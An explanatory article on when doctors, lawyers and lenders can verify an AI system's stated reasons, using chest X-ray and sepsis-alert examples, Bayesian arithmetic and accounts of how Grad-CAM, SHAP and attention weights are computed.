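# When can experts check an AI's explanation? Verifiable evidence in medicine, law and credit

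## What can be checked in an AI's explanation?

Doctors, lawyers and lenders increasingly work with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that give reasons for their results. A program that reads X-rays may lay a coloured patch over part of the lung, a credit model may list the factors that raised an applicant's risk, and a legal research tool may write a paragraph that cites court decisions. Checking such an explanation means finding out whether the reasons hold without simply trusting the system. Anyone with the right professional training can check some of these reasons, but only people who can experiment on the system itself can check the others.

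An output is whatever the model returns for one case, such as "fluid around the left lung, 97%", a credit score or a draft answer to a legal question. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, call it the "model conclusion", the end point of a chain of calculations that starts from the input data. An explanation is whatever the system presents as the reason for one such output. Rizzo and colleagues split explanations into the information that comes from the model and the meaning that a person gives it. For example, a red patch over the lower left lung comes from the model, but "the model saw fluid there" is the reader's interpretation, which can be wrong. A domain expert is someone who could judge the case without the system, such as a radiologist, a lawyer or a credit analyst, and who may know nothing about how the model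 works.

Explanations come in a handful of forms:

- An importance score is a number for how much one input, such as income or age, contributed to the output. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) uses a credit-risk example to show that software can turn the same scores into a plain list of contributions or into a connected story about why the applicant looks risky.
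- A heat map is a coloured overlay showing which parts of an image most affected the output.
- Some systems show similar past cases. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for practising doctors, advise readers to ask whether those cases come from the relevant patient population.
- Written reasons are sentences, nowadays usually the work of a language model, that state why the output is what it is.
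- Citations name a source, such as a judgment, a guideline or a page in a file, that the reader can open.

Products often combine several of these. The facts, image findings or sources that an explanation names, in whatever form, are its stated evidence.

### One X-ray, three questions

Pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid in the narrow space between the lung and the chest wall. When the patient stands, the fluid sinks and, if there is enough, fills the corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs, which radiologists call the costophrenic angle. According to the teaching site Radiology Masterclass, this angle is sharp on a normal X-ray. It is called "blunted" when something rounds it off.

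An AI system may report an effusion on a chest X-ray and explain that the costophrenic angle is blunted. *Toward Clinically Explainable AI for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) includes sample answers like this. One reports likely effusions "as the costophrenic angles are blunted", with increased density in the lower lung fields. Another, from Google's medical model MedGemma, reports no obvious effusion and gives the absence of blunting as a reason.

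A radiologist can make three checks on the blunted angle. The truth check is whether the angle is in fact blunted. The support check is whether blunting, if present, justifies the reading of fluid. The faithfulness check is whether the model's output depended on the angle at all. Durak and colleagues make similar distinctions, asking for separate judgements of a written reason's factual accuracy, its grounding in the input, its faithfulness and its clinical usefulness. Their list has no exact counterpart to the support check.

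A trained radiologist can check whether the statement is true by looking at the corner on the film, without knowing anything about the model. The answer is not always a clear yes or no, because blunting comes in degrees. In its *Study Syllabus for Classification of Radiographs of Pneumoconioses*, a course for doctors who read films for dust disease, the US public health agency CDC tells readers not to record minimal blunting, because it is common in people with no dust exposure. A standard film sets the lower limit for recording blunting. Without a shared limit, two competent readers could disagree about whether the AI's statement is true. A written reason may also contain more than one statement. The sample answer about blunted angles and increased density needs at least two separate checks against the film. Researchers therefore often split such text into atomic claims, each small enough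 to be true or false by itself, and verify each one against a source. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) adopts this method from work on long factual texts.

For the support check, the radiologist has to know what else can blunt the costophrenic angle. Radiopaedia's *Blunting of the costophrenic angle* describes the sign as usually indicating a small effusion but far from proof of one, and lists pleural thickening, scarring, partial lung collapse and emphysema as other causes. The radiologist Ben Felson found incidental blunting in 1.2% of 600 healthy military recruits and attributed it to old pleural disease. Radiology Masterclass' *Chest X-ray Abnormalities* includes a long-term smoker's film with a sharp left angle and a blunt right one, so the statement "the right angle is blunted" passes the truth check. But the windpipe and the structures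 around it have shifted to the right, which means the right lung has lost volume, and effusions do not cause volume loss. A doctor who confirmed only the blunting would have accepted the wrong diagnosis. The patient had a lung cancer that blocked the airways and collapsed part of the lung.

A sharp angle is not conclusive either. *Comparative Interpretation of CT and Standard Radiography of the Pleura* (Ilsen, Vandenbroucke and colleagues, 2016) reports that 200 mL or more of fluid usually blunts the angle, but that 500 mL or even more can be present without any blunting. The lack of blunting, which MedGemma gave as its reason, is therefore fairly weak evidence that there is no fluid. The MedGemma answer does add that a small effusion is hard to detect on one film, and it recommends further imaging if a doctor suspects one.

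Further imaging can test an AI's conclusion directly, without testing its explanation. *When the Diaphragm Deceives* (Miravent, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes an 87-year-old man who came to a Portuguese health centre short of breath. The centre had no radiologist on site. Commercial software flagged fluid on both sides of his chest, with a likelihood of 97% on the left and 77% on the right. Its heat map highlighted the left costophrenic angle and, more faintly, the right base. The textbook signs were hard to see on the right, where the angle was poorly defined and the fluid had no typical curved upper edge, but a radiographer found fluid there too with ultrasound. Ultrasound detects effusions with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 93% in the pooled data the paper cites, so the scan is good evidence that the software was right, though not of why it was right. A quick, harmless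 second test may well be more useful than any explanation, but none is available for many decisions in medicine and most in law and lending.

Whether the model relied on the angle is a fact about the model, so an expert cannot check it by looking more closely at the film or knowing more medicine. In *From explanation to intervention*, Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network that caught 95.0% of effusions and correctly cleared 97.5% of healthy chests. They then translated its internal image detectors into a short set of if-then rules, which reproduced 98.2% of its decisions. The rules relied on five detectors. One responded to the outline of the heart, one to the upper middle of the chest, two to the area of the right collarbone, and one to nothing that anybody could interpret. None responded to the costophrenic angle. The heart's outline makes medical sense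 as a sign of effusion because fluid hides the heart's border. The researchers suggest that the collarbone area, which makes no medical sense as a sign, may indicate the patient's position. If this network had come with an explanation that cited a blunted angle, the explanation could have been true and medically sound but unrelated to how the network reached its answer.

However, the rules are an approximation. After a medical professional's review, the team replaced the odd detectors with more sensible ones, and the new rules still matched 97.0% of the network's decisions, so more than one explanation fits the same behaviour almost equally well.

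A less invasive method is to alter the input and see whether the output changes. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models that take in both pictures and text yes-or-no questions about X-rays. They then blacked out the region that radiologists had marked as showing the finding, and asked again. For pleural effusion, only 5.9% of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers changed, and 25.0% of Qwen3-VL-32B's. An unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored the effusion, because the mask covered one region at a time and some X-rays had several marked regions. The researchers also swapped in another patient's X-ray with the opposite finding. Across all findings, about half of each model's correct answers then changed, though ideally all of them would have. The models gave no reasons, but if one had cited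 the marked region as its reason, that explanation would often have been a poor guide to what the answer depended on.

For their experiments, Ngan and colleagues needed access to the model's inner workings, and Lotfinia and colleagues needed to run the model repeatedly on altered images. A doctor looking at a finished result usually has neither kind of access. The doctor can still judge whether the explanation sounds right, a quality researchers call plausibility. But Durak and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation with no bearing on the model's calculation looks exactly like a faithful one. Specialists also have trouble telling the two apart. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the answers, confidence levels and explanations of breast-imaging models were largely disconnected from the images, but could not establish whether the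 explanations reflected the decision process or were rationalisations after the fact. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers use indirect tests, whose results vary between tasks and models.

### Decisions about one person

When a music recommender makes an error, the listener wastes a few minutes. A misread X-ray, a wrongly refused mortgage or a court filing that relies on a bad precedent can seriously harm a particular person, even if the system performs well on average.

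A named professional usually answers for the decision. The UK's General Medical Council, in *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI, as does the Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care*. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, that the health care provider is the liable party in most US states. The American Medical Association instead wants accountability to fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm, and Durak and colleagues point out that hospitals and manufacturers may share liability, depending on the jurisdiction. Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that clinicians must keep responsibility for the judgement itself even where AI matches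 or surpasses them at diagnosis, because they must also weigh a patient's circumstances and take responsibility for the outcome, and accuracy is not enough for either (UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their case). A professional with these responsibilities needs grounds that they can inspect, and some researchers go further, holding that explanations improve decisions only where they help a person verify the output.

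The outcome may also come too late to correct the mistake, or never come. The man in the Portuguese case refused a transfer to hospital and left against medical advice, so the staff could test the reading only while he was in the room. In lending, an applicant whom the bank turns down never produces the repayment record that could have shown the refusal to be wrong.

### Checking one case and validating a system

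Validation means running a system on many cases with known answers and counting how often it is right. It is indispensable, but it doesn't show whether a particular output is right. If 100 of every 1,000 patients had an effusion, Ngan and colleagues' network, given its accuracy, would flag 95 of them and miss five. It would also flag 2.5% of the other 900, which is 22 or 23 people. Roughly one flag in five would be false, even though the network's accuracy figures are excellent. The doctor couldn't tell from those figures which flags were false, but might be able to by looking at the angle and the rest of the film. Conversely, a doctor who confirms the reason in one patient learns very little about how the system will do on the next hundred.

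A model can also score well in validation for bad reasons. Durak and colleagues recount that models for detecting a collapsed lung learned to recognise the chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a model scores well on X-rays of patients many of whom already have drains, but is most likely to miss a collapsed lung in patients who have not yet been treated. Lotfinia and colleagues found that a language model given no image scored 91.8% on a set of 452 questions in which the finding was always present. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%.

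Researchers could also validate explanations over many cases by counting how often the stated evidence is true, supports the conclusion and influenced the output. They have seldom done this in radiology. A systematic review that Durak and colleagues cite covered 490 studies of deep learning published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 included some method of explanation, and one formally measured the quality of the explanations.

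## What separates a checkable reason from a broad one?

Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of the organs that sets in when the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. Some hospitals run software that watches patients' records and warns staff when sepsis looks likely. Suppose such a system raises an alert at 07:00 for a patient on a surgical ward. The alert and its figures are invented. Its reason could take any of these forms:

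- "Vital signs and laboratory values mattered most."
- "Lactate contributed most."
- "Lactate is high."
- "Lactate 4.1 mmol/L at 06:40, up from 1.8 at 22:10."

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, and for other reasons. Doctors usually treat a level of 2 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) or more as a warning sign.

A broad reason names only a kind of data or a general region, such as "the lower lung". The explanation "vital signs and laboratory values mattered most" is broad, and it gives a doctor almost nothing to check. Nearly every hospital patient has both, so the explanation fits a healthy patient as well as a dying one. The claim that they mattered most is about the model, so the doctor would have to experiment on the model to test it.

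"Lactate contributed most" narrows the search to one test. If the laboratory never measured lactate, the doctor knows that something has gone wrong. But the reason includes no value, so a doctor who finds a normal result of 1.1 can't conclude that the explanation is false. The model might have used the fact that the test was ordered, since doctors tend to order it when they are already worried.

The statement "lactate is high" describes the patient rather than the model, and it can be false, but it is still imprecise. If the patient's lactate was 2.3 in the evening and 1.6 in the morning, one doctor could call the statement true and another could call it out of date. Similarly, X-ray readers can disagree about whether an angle is "blunted" if they share no standard for how much blunting counts.

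"Lactate 4.1 mmol/L at 06:40, up from 1.8 at 22:10" is a specific reason, because it states a particular fact and where to find it. The doctor can open the results list, find the two entries and compare them in seconds. This check would expose a wrong number, an old result or a result from another patient. The test name and times are the pointer, the part of an explanation that shows where the evidence is. The pointer might be a line number in a note or a paragraph number in a judgment.

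The detail also helps with the support check, which is judging whether the evidence justifies the conclusion. Lactate has more than doubled in eight and a half hours. A doctor who knows that the patient had a seizure at 06:15 has a possible explanation other than sepsis, because seizures raise lactate. "Lactate is high" would not have let the doctor match the rise to the seizure. Even so, a confirmed lactate of 4.1 doesn't prove that the patient has sepsis or that the model used the result at all.

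Reasons in credit and law also range from broad to specific. "Credit history" is a broad reason for refusing a loan, while "60 days late on the car loan in March" is specific enough for both the lender and the applicant to look up. US rules already require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. In legal research, "the case law supports this" is the broadest kind of reason, and a numbered paragraph of a named judgment is the most specific.

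### What makes the lactate reason checkable

A checkable reason states one fact at a time. Strictly, the lactate line states two, one for each result, plus a subtraction that anyone can do. "The patient meets the criteria for systemic inflammation" is harder to check. Under a common definition, it means that at least two signs out of temperature, heart rate, breathing and white blood cell count are abnormal, so the doctor has to work out which ones the system used. "Temperature 38.6 at 05:50" and "heart rate 112 at 05:50" are easier to check, but neither means much alone, so the doctor must put them back together. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) describe earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some bad arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict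 was unreliable.

Without the pointer, the doctor would have to search for the result. A patient who has spent two weeks in intensive care may have thousands of results, and a true statement about one of them is of little use if the doctor needs twenty minutes to find that result.

The evidence must also exist independently of the model. A laboratory analyser produced the 4.1, and the result would be in the record even if the hospital had never bought the software. A "deterioration index of 0.83" calculated by the same software is just as precise, but a doctor who looks it up finds only the model's own output. A summary that a language model wrote from the notes has the same weakness unless the doctor can trace it back to them.

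There must also be some possible finding that would show the reason to be false. The lactate line would be false if the 06:40 entry gave any other number, but it is hard to think of a finding that would refute "vital signs and laboratory values".

Finally, the expert must have the skill and time to do the check. A ward doctor can read a lactate result but may be unable to judge a subtle change in a heart tracing. The complete list of weights in a large statistical model is precise and true, but nobody could work through it at a bedside. Skill also seems to affect who checks. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with 16 clinicians, the senior clinicians verified the system's output more actively than the junior ones.

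### What a passed check is worth

A reason can have all these properties and still tell the doctor very little. A passed check is evidence for the output only if the check would probably have failed had the output been wrong. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

P(right | pass) = P(right) × P(pass | right) ÷ [P(right) × P(pass | right) + P(wrong) × P(pass | wrong)]

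In a hypothetical example, a system issues 400 alerts, of which 300 (75%) are right. The reason given passes the doctor's check in 95% of the right cases, which is 285 alerts. If the reason is broad, it will also pass in most of the wrong cases, say 90 of the 100. Then 285 of the 375 alerts that pass are right, or 76%, so a pass raises the doctor's confidence by only one percentage point. If the reason is specific and passes in only 20 of the 100 wrong cases, 285 of the 305 alerts that pass are right, and confidence rises to 93%.

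The two reasons differ even more when an alert fails the check. With the broad reason, 15 right alerts and 10 wrong ones fail, so a doctor who dismissed a failed alert would be wrong 60% of the time. With the specific reason, 15 right alerts and 80 wrong ones fail, so the doctor would be wrong 16% of the time.

This calculation depends mainly on the ratio between the two pass rates, which is about 1.06 for the broad reason (95 to 90) and 4.75 for the specific one (95 to 20). Detail alone doesn't change the ratio. "The patient was born on 3 May 1951" is precise and easy to look up, but it is equally likely to be true whether or not the patient has sepsis. Likewise, software that copies laboratory results without error would always pass a check of accuracy alone. To bring the lower pass rate near 20%, the doctor has to check whether the lactate is really 4.1 and also judge whether that level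 points to sepsis in this patient. A specific reason makes the second judgement possible.

Zhang and colleagues build the same requirement into a formal procedure. A person questions a language model about a fixed claim, accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it as soon as one fails. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model answers, so requests for clarification don't count. In their example, a conference organiser wants to know whether a timetable is free of clashes, and picks one of its requirements at random to check against the fixed records. If there are 50 requirements and the timetable breaks one, the organiser has a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. That chance is low, but it is guaranteed, and the model can't steer the organiser towards requirements the timetable meets.

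A sepsis alert has no such guarantee, because the software selects which facts to display. Passing a check is therefore weaker evidence that the alert is right. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which a human adviser argued for an assigned answer, sometimes a wrong one, to a less informed judge. Many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

Adding more checks does not always help, because people make mistakes. Someone who performs each check correctly 98% of the time will complete ten without a mistake only about 82% of the time, so if a single failed check means rejection, up to 18% of true claims could be rejected. Zhang and colleagues prove that several small checks can be more reliable than one large check for the same total effort, provided that each small check is easy enough. Their simulations used a second language model in place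 of the person, so how easy the checks must be for real people remains an open question.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the two pass rates in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, which tested whether language models' written justifications help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones in mathematics and factual questions. They sorted the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without seeing the justification. They then measured the raters' accuracy with the justification in each group and averaged the four figures. A rater who accepts every answer scores 50% by this measure, however often the model is right.

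The most accurate of the seven models they compared tended to score among the lowest, mostly because of its scores on wrong answers. They also followed a smaller model, Tulu 3.1, through its training. At one stage, raters who saw its justifications caught 71.7% of the wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that they had missed when they saw only the answer. After further training on which responses people prefer, they caught 60.2%. In the Bayes example's terms, the pass rate for these wrong answers rose from 28% to 40%. The researchers suggest that the training made all the justifications more fluent and so removed cues that had revealed the errors.

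Most of the raters were language models. In a smaller test on competition mathematics, 19 undergraduates judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. Zhu and colleagues also tried to fix the justifications. Changing the style or adding statements of confidence did not help, but adding information from outside the original text, such as the results of an external fact-check, did.

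### Explanations as a way to verify the answer

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) offers the best-known theory of why explanations so often disappoint. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Helping the person understand how the model works is not enough, and they consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for an isolated decision. They measure success by complementary performance, which means the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

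The model case is a maze. The AI claims that there is a way out and draws the route. Finding a route through a large maze can take a long time, but anyone can follow a drawn line and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer scientists know many problems like this, where a solution is hard to find but easy to confirm with a short piece of evidence called a certificate. A completed Sudoku grid is a familiar example of a certificate.

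Even in the maze, verification is one-sided. If the line runs through a wall, the explanation is bad, but there may still be another way out. Someone who catches the mistake has to solve the maze from scratch and has saved no time. Similarly, if the 06:40 lactate in the sepsis alert turns out to be 1.4, the doctor has lost a reason to suspect sepsis, but the patient may still have it.

Verification is also a matter of degree. Fok and Weld expect that a line covering 90% of the route through the maze would still help, because it makes the rest easy to find. They then change the question to which of three exits is nearest. A route to the exit that the AI recommends is then of little use, since the person knows nothing about the other two. They conjecture that showing the shortest routes to all three exits would help. That seems right only if the person trusts that each route is the shortest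 to its exit, which is about as hard to confirm as the original question. Diagnosis often resembles the maze with three exits, because a doctor can't conclude much from evidence for sepsis without comparing it with the evidence for a bleed or a drug reaction.

Explanations of the same form can differ in whether they are verifiable. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives his birthplace. The reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. In another, the AI calls a film review positive and highlights phrases such as those praising the special effects. The phrases are in the review, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. The reader has to read the whole review to find that out, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

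Experts cannot verify some outcomes from any explanation. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications, one from a borrower who later repays and the other from a borrower who defaults. A loan officer can verify every fact in both files without learning which borrower will default.

Even perfect verification would have a limited benefit. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases and the person, working alone, is right in a share *h*. If the person can always tell when the AI is right and solves the remaining cases unaided, together they are right in a share *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that is right 10% of the time on a hard image-sorting task. With its help, a person who scores 80% alone would reach 82%, and a person who scores 50% would reach 55%. If the AI were right 75% of the time, like the invented sepsis alert, the person who scores 80%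 alone would reach 95%. The formula assumes that people do as well on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the others, which is probably optimistic.

To support the theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from published experiments by whether the explanations allowed verification:

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Tasks | Person and AI together beat either alone | No such gain | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
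| Yes | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 24 | 0 | 21 | 3 |

The split is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves, after the results were public, and whether a task counts as verifiable is partly a judgement call. The five tasks are a small sample and none is medical, while a study of sepsis treatment is among the 21 without a gain. The table also compares different tasks, and those with verifiable explanations, such as mazes and factual questions, tend to have definite answers. The kind of task may therefore explain the gains just as well as the explanations do. The table can't show whether doctors in the sepsis study would have done better with more specific reasons. The paper was last revised in early 2024, so the table leaves out later studies.

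A later experiment does vary the explanation while keeping the task fixed. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave people answers that an AI had extracted from popular science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had planted errors in about 30% of the answers. One group could check the answers against the full article. A second group saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer. A third saw an explanation by a language model, which the researchers had told to justify the answer.

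Both kinds of help saved time. People with the three paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as people with the full article, but people with the model's explanation accepted more of the answers and were less likely to notice the wrong ones. Accepting an AI's wrong output is called over-reliance. The paragraphs served as a pointer to the source's own words. But Irons and colleagues think the full document may be better for complicated answers. The participants were not experts in the subject and nothing was at stake for a patient or client, so it is only a reasonable guess that the result would hold in hospitals.

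A pointer can help a reader who could have found the same passage unaided, but only if the reader has limited time, attention or skill. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation calculated from a model's inputs and prediction can't improve an ideal reasoner's decisions on average. Such a reasoner already has the inputs and the prediction and knows how they relate to the true state of affairs, so the explanation adds no information. It can help other people by drawing their attention to information they had available but missed. The sepsis alert does this if the doctor had not yet seen the 06:40 result.

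Guo and colleagues also used hospital records and chest X-rays to estimate how useful several kinds of explanation are without the underlying data. Importance scores and similar past cases each carried much less information about the patient's condition than the data did, so a reader would have to go back to the data to decide well. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI help. About half of the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve the decisions. That result fits Fok and Weld's theory, but it averages over many kinds of explanation, so it can't show whether the checkable ones helped.

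### Recognising an answer one could not have found

Psychologists studied the same problem decades ago, with a human colleague in place of the AI. When one member of a group solves a puzzle, the others sometimes accept the answer at once and sometimes outvote it. Which happens depends largely on how demonstrable the problem is. *The more the merrier?* calls a problem highly demonstrable if members who failed to solve it would still be likely to recognise a correct solution. In such cases "truth wins", meaning that one member with the right answer is enough for the group to adopt it. According to *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, the strength of that member's argument, rather than their confidence, predicts whether the majority is persuaded.

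In 1986, Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for demonstrability, which Fok and Weld apply to AI. The group must share a system of words or mathematics. It must have enough information to reach a solution within that system. The members who can't solve the problem must know enough to recognise a solution. And the member who has solved it must have the ability, motivation and time to show the others.

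The lactate result meets these conditions because hospital staff share the units, the result is in the record, and any doctor can read it. The diagnosis of sepsis may not meet the second condition. At 07:00 the information needed to settle it may not exist yet, because bacteria from a blood sample can take a day or more to grow in the laboratory. So the stated evidence can be demonstrable even when the conclusion is not. Laughlin and John Adamopoulos, who coined the term in 1980, placed tasks on a scale from those with a demonstrably correct answer to matters of judgement, where a group can at best reach consensus. Fok and Weld put the assessment of loan applications at the judgement end.

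### What intensive-care staff ask for

Clinicians' requests partly overlap with these properties. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's vital signs will set off the hospital's early-warning score. Each alert came with the three factors that had contributed most to it.

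Ten of the 14 asked for data they could act on, such as the trend in breathing rate or blood pressure over time, rather than isolated routine figures. The "up from 1.8 at 22:10" in the lactate line is the kind of data they wanted. One senior nurse saw little value in an alert that cited length of stay, because everybody knows patients who stay longer run more risks. Nine asked for context beyond vital signs, including the patient's history and other illnesses. A junior nurse wanted the alert to start with the likely cause, sepsis, instead of a temperature or heart rate. Staff may therefore want the conclusion as well as the facts, although the conclusion is harder to check.

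They also had little time. Seven wanted explanations to be short and optional, and six wanted to see how certain the prediction was or where it might be biased. One doctor asked for "shades of confidence" instead of a bare score. These numbers count only the people who raised a subject in an open conversation, so they don't measure how many would have agreed if asked.

Twelve of the 14 staff linked their trust to whether the system agreed with their own view of the patient. This is risky because an explanation can match what a doctor already believes and still be wrong about the record. Six of the staff trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Rahman and colleagues showed them two methods that gave different factors for the same alert. Only one had picked out the vital sign that set off the alarm, but the staff were mostly untroubled because they would examine the patient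 anyway. Every prediction in these scenarios was correct, so we can't tell from the interviews whether a better explanation would have helped anyone catch a false alarm.

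## Why are heat maps and importance scores hard to check?

Heat maps and importance scores are the most common explanations in medical AI. A heat map might show a red patch over the lower left lung, and an importance score might give lactate "+20". Both look precise, but because of how software calculates them, a doctor can rarely show that either is false by examining the patient or the record.

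### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Many medical heat maps come from Grad-CAM, short for Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional neural networks, which pass many small pattern detectors over an image. Each detector in a layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly it responded at each place. In two of the networks the researchers used, the grids in the last convolutional layer are 14 by 14.

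To explain one output, such as a network's score for "effusion", the software takes four steps:

1. It calculates a gradient for every cell of every feature map. The gradient is the rate at which the effusion score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly.
2. It averages the gradients over each feature map, which gives the map a single weight. If *y* is the score, A(*k*, *i*, *j*) is the number in row *i* and column *j* of feature map *k*, and Z is the number of cells, then the weight is α(*k*) = (1/Z) × Σ ∂*y*/∂A(*k*, *i*, *j*), summed over all the cells.
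3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero: L(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σ α(*k*) × A(*k*, *i*, *j*)), summed over the feature maps.
4. It stretches this grid to the size of the image, turns the numbers into colours and lays them over the picture.

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. In a cell where their values are 4 and 3, the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the cell appears in a warm colour. In a cell where their values are 0 and 3, the total is −0.6, which becomes zero.

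The resulting map is coarse. A standard chest film is about 35 cm wide, so each of 14 columns would cover 2.5 cm. A patch two cells wide at the bottom of the lung could include the costophrenic angle, several ribs and part of the diaphragm. Step 3 also removes every region that counted against the finding, so the map can't show that a sharp angle on the other side lowered the score. And because software usually scales the colours to each image's own maximum, a red patch may appear even when all the totals are small.

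The software never produces a description of what the detectors responded to. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that their map could locate a cat in a photograph but left it unclear why the network had labelled it a "tiger cat". The stripes stood out only when they combined the map with a finer-grained method.

### How importance scores divide up a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is now the dominant explanation method in research on predicting complications of anaesthesia, according to Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that average and this patient's prediction among the inputs:

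prediction = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here φ₀ is the average prediction and each other φ is the contribution of one input. For a model that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results, an input's contribution is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value, provided that the inputs vary independently.

Suppose the sepsis alert comes from a model of this kind, with three inputs and an average risk score of 12 out of 100. All the figures are invented.

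| Input | Patient | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 4.1 | 1.6 | 8 | +20 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 112 | 88 | 0.25 | +6 |
| Temperature (°C) | 38.6 | 37.2 | 5 | +7 |

The contributions and the average add up to the patient's score: 12 + 20 + 6 + 7 = 45.

Most medical models are less simple, because the effect of one input depends on the others. Imagine a model that adds 30 points only if lactate and heart rate are both high. If the software fills in the patient's lactate first, nothing happens, and the heart rate then adds 30. In the opposite order, the lactate adds 30. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so each input gets 15. The general formula is

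φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where S is a set of inputs that the software has already filled in, v(S) is the prediction it expects from those alone, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out input i. Three inputs can come in six orders, but 20 can come in more than two quintillion, so software usually relies on shortcuts or estimates.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division meets three requirements: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing input gets zero, and an input's share does not shrink if the model changes so that the input matters more. SHAP is therefore a principled way to divide up a prediction, but "+20 for lactate" describes the model, so a doctor has nothing in the patient's record to compare it with. A lactate of 3.6 would also get +20 in a model that gave lactate a weight of 10. And if the laboratory had mixed up two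 blood samples, so that the 4.1 belonged to another patient, +20 would still describe the calculation correctly.

Many displays print the measured value next to the score, so the doctor can check the value but not the score. *EviGen* (2026) describes a system that pairs each score with an exact quotation from the patient's record and a reference to the entry. Separate software confirms that the quoted words are in that entry.

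Scores can also mislead readers about which inputs matter. Wang and colleagues warn that SHAP may divide importance arbitrarily between inputs that rise and fall together, such as systolic and mean blood pressure, so a low score for one of them doesn't mean blood pressure was unimportant.

Some published charts describe a group of patients rather than an individual. In *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, lactate, blood pressure and heart rate are among the most influential inputs, but the length of each bar is an average over patients, and both high and low values could affect the prediction. A hospital can use such a chart to check whether the model relies on sensible measurements, but a doctor can't use it to find out whether a particular patient's lactate is high.

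### What attention weights add up to

Many newer models, including language models, calculate attention weights. An attention weight sets how much one piece of the input, such as a word or a test result, feeds into the next stage of the calculation. The model first gives each piece a relevance score s and then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of piece i = exp(sᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(sⱼ)

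A model computes many sets of attention weights, so somebody has to choose which to display. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, 2025), a study in which people saw highlighted words in medical abstracts, averaged the weights from the model's final layer.

Developers sometimes add up the weights by category, which can produce explanations such as "laboratory values mattered most". Suppose a record contains 40 laboratory results with a weight of 0.01 each, ten vital signs with 0.03 each, and one nurse's note with 0.30. The totals are 40% for laboratory values, 30% for vital signs and 30% for the note. Laboratory values come first only because there are so many of them, although the note has 30 times the weight of any single result. The total also leaves out what the results were, so a patient with a lactate of 4.1 and another with 1.1 could both get "laboratory values,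 40%".

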